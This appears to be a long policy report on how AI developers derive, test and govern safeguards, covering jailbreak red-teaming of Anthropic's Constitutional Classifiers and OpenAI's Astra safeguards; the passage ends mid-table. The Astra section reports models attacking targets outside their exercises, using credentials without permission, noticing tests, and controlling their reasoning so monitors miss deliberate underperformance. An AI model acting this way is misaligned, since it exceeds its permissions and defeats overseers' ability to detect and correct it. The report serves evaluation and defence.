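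OpenAI checks the customer but lets the customer choose the users. In a separate programme for its general models, OpenAI tries to deal with this by contract. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include controls against insiders, a named person who oversees access, and notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. If the invented developer copied the 24-hour term, a customer could wait a day before sending the report that starts R3's 72 hours, so a bypass could stay open for 96 hours without anyone breaking a rule. The developer would do better to start the 72 hours when the customer first suspects misuse.

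Companies disagree about how many people should have access to their cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its cyber programme, while Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI has since been more cautious with its strongest tools. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. A large programme helps more defenders but gives criminals more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe.

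Anthropic has been slower to open its best models to biologists. In August, its *Expanding support for scientists* announced that Claude Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions while the company worked with the US government on an access programme for its Mythos-class models. In the meantime, university laboratories with good reason to ask such questions had to use a weaker model.

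R1 covers the invented developer's vetted tier, as it does its other products. The tier's safeguards must stop a novice from borrowing a biologist's login, which is a different problem from stopping a novice who tries to prompt their way past a filter.

### Who can stop a release

A procedure also needs someone with the authority to refuse approval. At OpenAI, leadership makes the decisions, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. OpenAI says the advisory group consists of its own leaders from across the company. The board of OpenAI Ireland also has an oversight role for European purposes.

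At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this decision. Their approval is required only when the argument depends heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review, and the choice of reviewers has required its approval. These powers help the Trust learn of problems but don't let it block an ordinary release.

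Neither company's ordinary process requires approval from people independent of the business. The executives who decide are also responsible for revenue, and delaying a model costs money. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with them, since they can act quickly and see the whole company, and leaders at both companies have held back models this year. But those leaders had been persuaded to delay. An independent veto would matter when the safety staff think a model is too dangerous and the chief executive disagrees.

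Advisers also need people to gather evidence for them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company did split such a team among its product groups, its advisers would get their evidence from people whose managers wanted to launch.

Employees who see a rule broken are another check. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few executives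 to hide a bad result. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs cover vetoes and dissent reports.

The invented developer can make it easier to withdraw a feature than to restore it. One on-call lead can withdraw a feature, but restoring it takes two people, at least one of whom works outside the product team and has no bonus tied to sales. Restoring has the stricter check because a mistake there could give a novice the help R1 rules out, while a mistaken withdrawal loses some revenue and annoys customers.

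### Keeping old safeguards working

A filter can become less effective without anyone changing it, because attackers find new methods. The developer needs to hear about these early, and a *bug bounty* pays outsiders to report them. The Frontier Model Forum describes programmes with rewards set in advance, a clear scope and a procedure for verifying submissions. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of the strongest models costs more than $14,000 to find, so a $5,000 reward might not cover the finder's expenses. If the developer pays only for universal jailbreaks, nobody has a financial reason to report the narrower ones that R3 also covers.

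Because criminals won't apply for a bounty, developers can use *threat intelligence*, which is information about what attackers are doing and planning. Staff can collect it by investigating banned accounts or watching forums where people trade jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic planned to update its classifiers with what it learned from monitoring, incidents, bounties and red teams, and to share intelligence with partners.

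Any repair can cause new failures. A classifier retrained to catch one jailbreak may start missing an older one, or block a nurse's question about vaccines. *Regression tests* check for this by repeating tests the system passed before. After each change, the invented developer runs all its stored jailbreaks, together with ordinary biology questions. It also does this when it changes the main model, since the new model may behave differently with the same classifier.

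Scheduled reassessment is much slower. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It may skip the update if, for example, the model's abilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month. An attacker can do a great deal in six months, so some events have to trigger an immediate reassessment.

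OpenAI writes down foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. This is a useful habit, because people who have just approved a release may later be reluctant to admit that something important has changed. The invented developer's list might look like this:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak yields ten usable answers | The result of the last 200-hour attack | Repairs the bypass and repeats the attack |
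| The model gains a web-search tool | The value of filtering its training data | Tests it again with search switched on |
| A stronger model replaces the old one | All earlier test results | Retrains the probe and repeats every test |
| A customer resells access | An assumption behind R1 | Cuts off the resale and checks other customers |

Developers differ in what prompts them to update a safety report or repeat an assessment. OpenAI would update its report if, for example, further training changed a model's abilities, a new integration raised the risk or a serious incident occurred. One developer, answering the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, listed changes to infrastructure or application code and new threat conditions among its reasons for another red-team assessment. Anthropic publishes an analysis outside its normal schedule when it releases a significantly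 more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new jailbreak is not one of these triggers, but the company keeps assessing jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence.

Developers can act quickly when they reopen a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days. OpenAI slowed the release because of this uncertainty, then confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September after 25 days of further testing.

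### Safeguards that fell short after release

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, and halted the rollout of Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to stop distributing certain models to foreign users without a licence. According to HLTH (2026), the trouble began with an Amazon research report that described ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the government said it had found a way to jailbreak them. After the withdrawal, Anthropic worked with Amazon and the authorities on an improved classifier and other protections. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access.

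Outsiders found the weakness and a government forced the withdrawal, so the case is little evidence of how fast Anthropic would have acted alone. It does show the value of being able to withdraw a model from only some users. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some organisations in Anthropic's closed cybersecurity programme could still use Mythos Preview. Ordinary Fable 5 customers, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong, lost access.

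A safeguard can also fail by blocking too much. When Fable's biology filter blocks a request, the system passes it to a weaker model. IntuitionLabs reports that a classifier update in August 2026 reduced these transfers by about 85%. This probably made the model far more useful to biologists, but unless the developer also tests for harmful answers, it won't know whether the update removed false alarms or real protection.

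Procedures can also fail. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The extension may have been sensible, but outsiders have reason to question why Anthropic doubled a deadline it had missed by only three days, and they can do so only because it published the lapse.

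### Drills, records and audits

A written procedure is weak evidence that R3 holds. The invented developer can test the procedure with a *drill*. A manager plants a harmless bypass in a test copy of the product, has someone report it at an awkward hour, such as 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and times the response without warning the on-call team. The drill should sometimes continue until someone withdraws a feature from the test copy, since an engineer who has never used that authority may hesitate. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar exercises in which one team attacks the safeguards while another monitors and defends them.

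Showing that a team is reliable takes many drills. A team with a 25% chance of missing the deadline would still pass ten independent drills in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Ruling out a 5% chance of failure with the same confidence would take 56 successful drills in a row, or more than four years of monthly drills. The developer therefore also needs records of real bypasses.

These records should show every repair time, because an average can hide a failure. If staff close 19 bypasses in 24 hours each and one in 300 hours, the average is 37.8 hours, well under the 72-hour limit, but the slow repair still violates R3. Someone may also have used a bypass for weeks before the first report, so staff should search old logs for earlier uses. The repair would still count as prompt under R3, but the search would show that monitoring had missed the attack. Searching old logs requires the developer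 to keep users' conversations for longer, which reduces their privacy.

After an incident, a company can test whether its usual safeguards would have helped. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for testing when its model breached Hugging Face. Axios reports that, after retrospective tests, the company believed those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The tests are useful evidence about the safeguards, but not about the procedure that allowed staff to run the model without them.

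Outside auditors can check that the records are complete. OpenAI uses SOC 2 Type II audits to examine whether its security controls worked over a period of time, and an auditor could examine R3's repair log in much the same way. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a risk report came out on time without judging whether its conclusion was right.

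Companies rarely publish this kind of evidence. Attackers could learn from a detailed incident log which methods worked and how long they had before anyone noticed, and the log might expose customers' private business. A record of missed deadlines is also embarrassing, and under California's law it could help to prove that a company had broken its own published framework. The invented developer could avoid most of the security problem by waiting until each bypass is closed, then publishing the bypass's level on the triage scale and the hours from first report to repair, without describing the method, though it would still have to disclose the 300-hour repair.

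## Two published derivations: biological weapons and cyberattacks

Companies rarely publish repair logs or the results of drills, but two have published fairly detailed accounts of how they got from a safety requirement to a release. Anthropic published its account in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic was mainly concerned with biological weapons and OpenAI with cyberattacks.

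### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it knew whether they were required, and kept testing the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside red-teamers found it unlike any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these protections, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

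ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which covers roughly the same ground as R1 and R3, and a security standard, which resembles R2. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic's safeguards had to make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. The standard has seven criteria, and Anthropic matched measures to each one. In shortened form:

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Main measures |
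|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Consultation with biosecurity experts |
| Defence in depth | Later layers could catch what earlier ones missed | Refusal training, classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Attacks during research, before release and through the bounty |
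| Rapid remediation | It would find and fix bypasses promptly | Retraining classifiers on variations of each new jailbreak |
| Monitoring | It had stated in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk | Offline monitoring, bounty, threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Other controls made up for relaxed safeguards | Vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | The model met the same criteria on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere |

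None of this defines "robust". Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company could not set a numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. The company therefore set out to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected a stricter reading of "robust" that would have required blocking every path, however unlikely, or blocking the likely ones with certainty.

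Anthropic was right not to read the standard as requiring certainty, since the standard calls for rapid repair, which is only needed if defences sometimes fail. But the company wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and it published the interpretation together with the results. Outsiders can't check whether it chose "significant obstacles" as its interpretation before or after it knew what its safeguards could do.

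The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it was much clearer about who those attackers were:

| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
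| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that this reasoning doesn't cover the case where a state steals the weights and they later leak to people who would benefit much more. It also calls the exclusion of insiders dubious. That exclusion probably applies to many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them can use that employee's access. R2 includes one bribed employee, so a company could meet the ASL-3 security standard and still fail R2.

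### From Anthropic's threat model to its safeguards

Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making a biological weapon requires a lot of knowledge and skill, and that attempts often fail. The company concluded that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, the person would have to find a universal jailbreak that also left the answers detailed and correct, so Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly to stop this kind of jailbreak. It did not try to stop people from obtaining single, commonly available facts.

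This assumption excluded a large part of the problem. A novice might instead get a good plan in one afternoon and carry it out over the following months without further help from the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how likely this was, and provisionally left such short interactions out of its main analysis.

It also listed seven ways someone could get sustained help. The most likely, in its view, was finding a working jailbreak through an internet search. The others were discovering a jailbreak, buying one, misusing a trusted customer's account, stealing the weights, using a copy someone else had stolen and released, and learning enough from innocent-looking questions.

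The central safeguard was a pair of *Constitutional Classifiers*, one for users' questions and one for the model's answers. Anthropic first writes a "constitution" that lists prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses and uses in between. A language model then generates example conversations of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, gives flexibility as the main advantage, because a developer can revise the constitution when a new threat appears and generate new training data from it.

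At release, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold includes three other kinds of weapons. Anthropic supplemented them with slower, more accurate monitoring of past conversations, and paid contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Its bug bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company reasoned that if a skilled person needed about 50 hours to find a good one, the top reward would amount to $520 an hour.

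Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. The company also began to cap the data leaving the systems that hold the weights, as in the invented developer's plan for R2. It called this control preliminary and said the limits were not yet low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.

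### What the red teams found in 2025

Most of the evidence for the classifiers came from people who attacked earlier versions. In one study, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that yielded about as much detail as an unguarded model. Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average.

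Anthropic scored the answers by counting the details they shared with an unguarded model's usual answers. Added up over the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored an average of 38.7 points, against 56.0 for the unguarded model. This suggests that attackers lost about 30% of the detail in getting past the classifiers. However, they moved on to the next question as soon as they reached a passing score, so they might have got more detail if they had continued. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones.

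These attackers were not testing the product that Anthropic released. The released classifiers were smaller, covered biology instead of chemistry, and had to block fewer harmless requests, all of which could have made them easier or harder to defeat. Anthropic used automated tests to check the new version:

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered with known jailbreaks to make 10,000 prompts | 99.7% |
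| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (earlier classifiers: 93.1%) |
| Material from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a set of stand-in questions about hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The two lowest figures are not very worrying, because VCT and WMDP leave out the most dangerous questions. The new classifiers missed 1.7% of the bounty attacks, compared with 6.9% for the old ones. But people had developed those attacks against the old classifiers, so the result doesn't show how long someone would need to find a new attack. Anthropic's bounty and other red-teaming found several jailbreaks that extracted relevant information, usually of much lower quality, and the company said it had effective fixes for them.

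Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether one of these jailbreaks would help a novice. It divided 24 people with a scientific education but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had the guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with internet search, even though they got an extra day because of technical problems. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would perform as poorly.

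The company tested its repair process separately. From a set of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, it generated variations on the earlier half and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying the new classifier in the product could take days. Retraining also raised the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. A developer with R3's 72-hour deadline would have to work on deployment first, since training is already fast.

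### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic concluded that its safeguards met the deployment standard. The closest its argument came to a quantitative estimate was a forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic would consider more burdensome measures if such jailbreaks proved far more common.

At this rate, a novice who works for 90 days would have access to a public jailbreak for 9 to 18 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on Anthropic's assumption that novices need help throughout the project. The safeguards would hinder a novice much less than forecast if the novice could save up questions and ask them all during nine days of access, unless the jailbreak also made the answers much worse.

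AI Lab Watch judged that Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that its safeguards were fairly robust, but not a full safety case. That seems right. Anthropic wrote that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and easy for almost anyone to use. The tests are good evidence that its classifiers raised the effort required to tens of hours of work by a skilled attacker, but they do not show how much danger remains.

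### Stronger classifiers and ASL-3 in 2026

Anthropic's researchers continued attacking the classifiers and found a weakness in the design. One classifier read the question and another read only the answer, so they could miss harm that was obvious only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes three successive replacements, the last of them for use in Anthropic's products.

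They also measured how much two of the attacks reduced the model's performance. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Anthropic's 2025 argument relied partly on jailbreaks making a model less useful. These results support that premise, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces performance less.

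The first replacement was a single classifier that reads the question along with the answer as the model writes it. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then added a cheaper classifier to screen traffic first, so that the expensive one checked only about 10% of it. In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's activations does the first check.

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores, z, over 16 consecutive tokens, a compromise between averaging over the whole answer and using the highest single score:

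score at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If harmful tokens score 0.95 and others 0.05, twenty harmful tokens in a row bring this average up to 0.95, but a single one brings it only to about 0.11. Each training label also covered a whole conversation, so a harmful answer with an innocent opening had one label, "harmful". The researchers therefore gave each position a weight proportional to e raised to its averaged score. A position that scores 2 then counts about 55 times as much as one that scores −2, so the training hardly penalises the probe for treating the innocent opening as innocent.

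The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. This is some of the best published support for choosing safeguards that rely on different information. Checking in stages still has its usual weakness, because an attack that the probe fails to flag never reaches the classifier.

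Red-teamers attacked all four systems with sets of eight questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
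| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the old pair of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' original research version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, more than seven times the final system's rate.

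The gain in robustness is less certain because the red-teamers found so few jailbreaks. If the newest system were only as strong as the oldest, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding no more than one. The researchers had also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions about the final system's forbidden subjects in enough detail. Nobody in the bounty had found one for the previous system either, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

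In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had introduced ASL-3, but it kept ASL-3 as a minimum for models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", and says that the specifics may change as long as the protection doesn't get weaker. This is easier to test than "robust" alone, because an outsider could repeat the old attacks and compare how many hours they take. The comparison would be useful only if attackers had not improved since 2025.

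### Astra: abilities and requirements

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do by itself. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, a security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, but Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reason to choose the higher rating, since one demonstration on a real browser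 counts for more than several failures elsewhere.

From this rating, OpenAI derived a requirement for each of two pathways:

- *Malicious users:* the safeguards must "robustly prevent" people from using Astra to develop attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish.
- *Unauthorised actions by the model:* Astra must be very well aligned, and the safeguards must quickly detect and contain any misaligned action that could cause serious harm.

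The malicious users include both well-resourced and small groups, people who split a project between accounts, and thieves using a trusted customer's login. OpenAI considered three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. This set of attackers is much broader than the people with basic technical training whom Anthropic considered, and OpenAI sets no limit on the attackers' money or time. OpenAI's requirement therefore covers more of the danger, but a red team would have trouble knowing when it had tried hard enough.

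### What stops a malicious user

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, with a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also check the model's activations. If they detect a possible problem, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate review determines whether the content is harmful. Another monitor scans all conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out those about cybersecurity or biology, and a model trained to reason about safety then selects which answers to block. Staff and automated reviewers can restrict or close accounts, and OpenAI reserves the most sensitive uses for vetted customers.

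In the best-known result, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and switched off the production classifiers, so this result measures only the refusal training. The difference was larger on high-risk biology prompts, where Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

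The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because AI attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. It does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol normally helped with 94% of dangerous biology requests. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt over several messages.

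The other 8.5% of the cyber prompts got past the model, and the refusal test can't show how many of them the other safeguards would have stopped. If those safeguards independently missed 10% of attacks, 0.85% of the prompts would get through. If they missed exactly the attacks that the model missed, all 8.5% would. OpenAI tested its misuse monitors on different material, including borderline conversations from real use and cases from its investigators, so its results for the monitors and the model can't simply be multiplied.

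OpenAI does have evidence about the full set of safeguards:

- *Old jailbreaks:* OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks and variations on them with the safeguards on. None produced a successful attack on ExploitBench, a test in which models turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Without the limits on its use, Astra scores 100% on this test.
- *New jailbreaks:* automated searches found additional methods that did get help with developing attacks. OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip), counting only the model under attack.
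- *Outside red teams:* four private organisations could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. None found a jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model capable enough to meet OpenAI's criteria for severity.

This is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards stop jailbreaks people already knew about. It is weaker evidence that they stop new ones, because OpenAI's own searches found some. OpenAI also doesn't report how many hours the four outside teams spent, so nobody can compare their failure with the 50 hours that Anthropic's attackers needed on average.

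In biology, SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, did test a version of Astra with safeguards. It found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. The refusal rate is lower than the 97.3% that Astra achieved without its classifiers on OpenAI's biology prompts. Adding safeguards can't have made Astra that much less safe, so the difference must come mostly from which requests the testers chose and how they graded the answers.

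In tests of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable. With the relaxed safeguards of a Daybreak Blue configuration, it completed 92%. OpenAI first gave the programme access to Astra with full safeguards and plans to relax them gradually. As it does, protection against malicious users who pass the vetting will depend much more on monitoring their activity.

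### What stops the model itself

To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to respect limits. As a second layer, a monitor reads Astra's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning Astra writes before and between actions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation if it detects a severe problem.

OpenAI based one test of the training on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding systems. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked it in 56% of the trials. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. When OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 59.6% of the trials, and Astra again made no attempts.

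The AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result in a similar test. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In OpenAI's test, the instructions didn't put the planted target off limits either, yet Astra respected that limit every time. The Institute noted that Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real.

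The same uncertainty affects the good results. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as using a password or key without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, up from 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded runs where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which is evidence that the improvement is not just due to Astra behaving better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more doubtful about its own results. It found this awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and concluded that it could infer little in either direction from low rates of misbehaviour.

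The monitor matters most if the training fails, and it catches some kinds of misbehaviour much better than others:

| What OpenAI instructed Astra to do | What the monitors caught |
|---|---|
| Attack the planted target | A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's internal services while hiding it | A specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly all of it; the production system sometimes failed to give it the highest priority, which alerts the security team |
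| Do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, while hiding it | A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught less than 11%, against nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol; the first stage of the production monitor caught almost none, for either model |

Astra can't easily hide conspicuous attacks, because they leave evidence in its actions. Deliberate failure, however, looks like ordinary failure, and a monitor can distinguish the two only by reading the model's written reasoning. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling that reasoning. In one set of tests, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform unnoticed. OpenAI observed this control when it instructed Astra to use it, and has not reported Astra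 doing so unprompted in normal use. Even so, the ability makes every other test in the record less reliable, since those results depend on the model not hiding what it can do.

The monitor also runs while the model works, so harm may occur before it intervenes. On some API requests, it can raise an alert but cannot join separate requests into one conversation or pause them automatically. OpenAI doesn't apply it to Astra on Chat Completions, an older interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

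### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership based their decision on an internal report, which the system card only summarizes. OpenAI announced the decision on 1 September and released Astra two days later. It gave no numerical pass mark for the safeguards, but it does publish numbers for judging dangerous abilities. On one virology test, for example, a score above 31% is a warning sign, and Astra scored 55.8%. Outsiders can therefore see roughly when OpenAI thinks a model needs strong safeguards, but not what result would have led it to judge Astra's too weak.

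Much of the published case compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a comparison can't replace a pass mark. Astra is also the more dangerous model. It received 53% fewer serious flags on the staff coding tasks, but its total risk would still be higher if each of its failures could do more than about twice as much harm as one of Sol's. The comparisons do strengthen one argument for the release, which is that a company choosing between the two models for the same work would probably be safer with Astra. They are much weaker support for giving users abilities that no earlier OpenAI model had.

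OpenAI has been open about several of these problems. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, included the decline in monitorability among its main points. Six days later, the company added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Publishing such evidence goes against a company's interests, which makes the favourable results more believable.

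### The two cases compared

| | ASL-3 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm | Risk "sufficiently" minimised on both pathways |
| Who could cause the harm | People with basic technical training | Small groups, well-resourced groups and the model itself |
| Best evidence about misuse | Four people out of 339 broke earlier classifiers, in 50 hours on average | Known jailbreaks failed, and four outside teams found no severe new one |
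| Main gap in that evidence | The released classifiers were different | No measure of how much effort the outside teams made |
| Most serious admitted weakness | Less protection if a little help is enough | Monitors can miss deliberate underperformance |

Anthropic had the easier task. It could concentrate on one type of person with one predictable need, and almost nobody has a good reason to ask the questions that its classifiers block. OpenAI has to stop attackers from doing things that defenders do every day, and it also has to consider a model that acts without any attacker. Anthropic's record comes closer to showing that its requirement was met, partly because its task was easier and partly because it chose a requirement it could meet.

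Neither company's record would meet the invented developer's requirements. Under R1, a tester must need more than 200 hours to get ten usable answers, and all four successful attackers in Anthropic's public challenge presumably had usable answers to eight questions well before that. Anthropic's newest classifiers might do better, but their 1,736 hours of testing were spread over many people, so they don't show how far one person would get in 200 hours. OpenAI hasn't published the testing hours for Astra, so it can't be checked against R1. R3 requires repairs within 72 hours. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, so some repairs would have missed that deadline. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for jailbreaks but doesn't commit to a repair time.

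## Measuring whether safeguards are strong enough

R1 requires that a tester need more than 200 hours to get ten usable answers. To find out whether that is true, the hypothetical developer has to attack its own products or pay others to do it, because it can't tell from the design of its filters. It also has to decide beforehand which results would count against each requirement.

To the kinds of evidence in the AI Security Institute's third step, a developer can add what it learns from real use after release. These sources measure different things:

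| Evidence | What it measures | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
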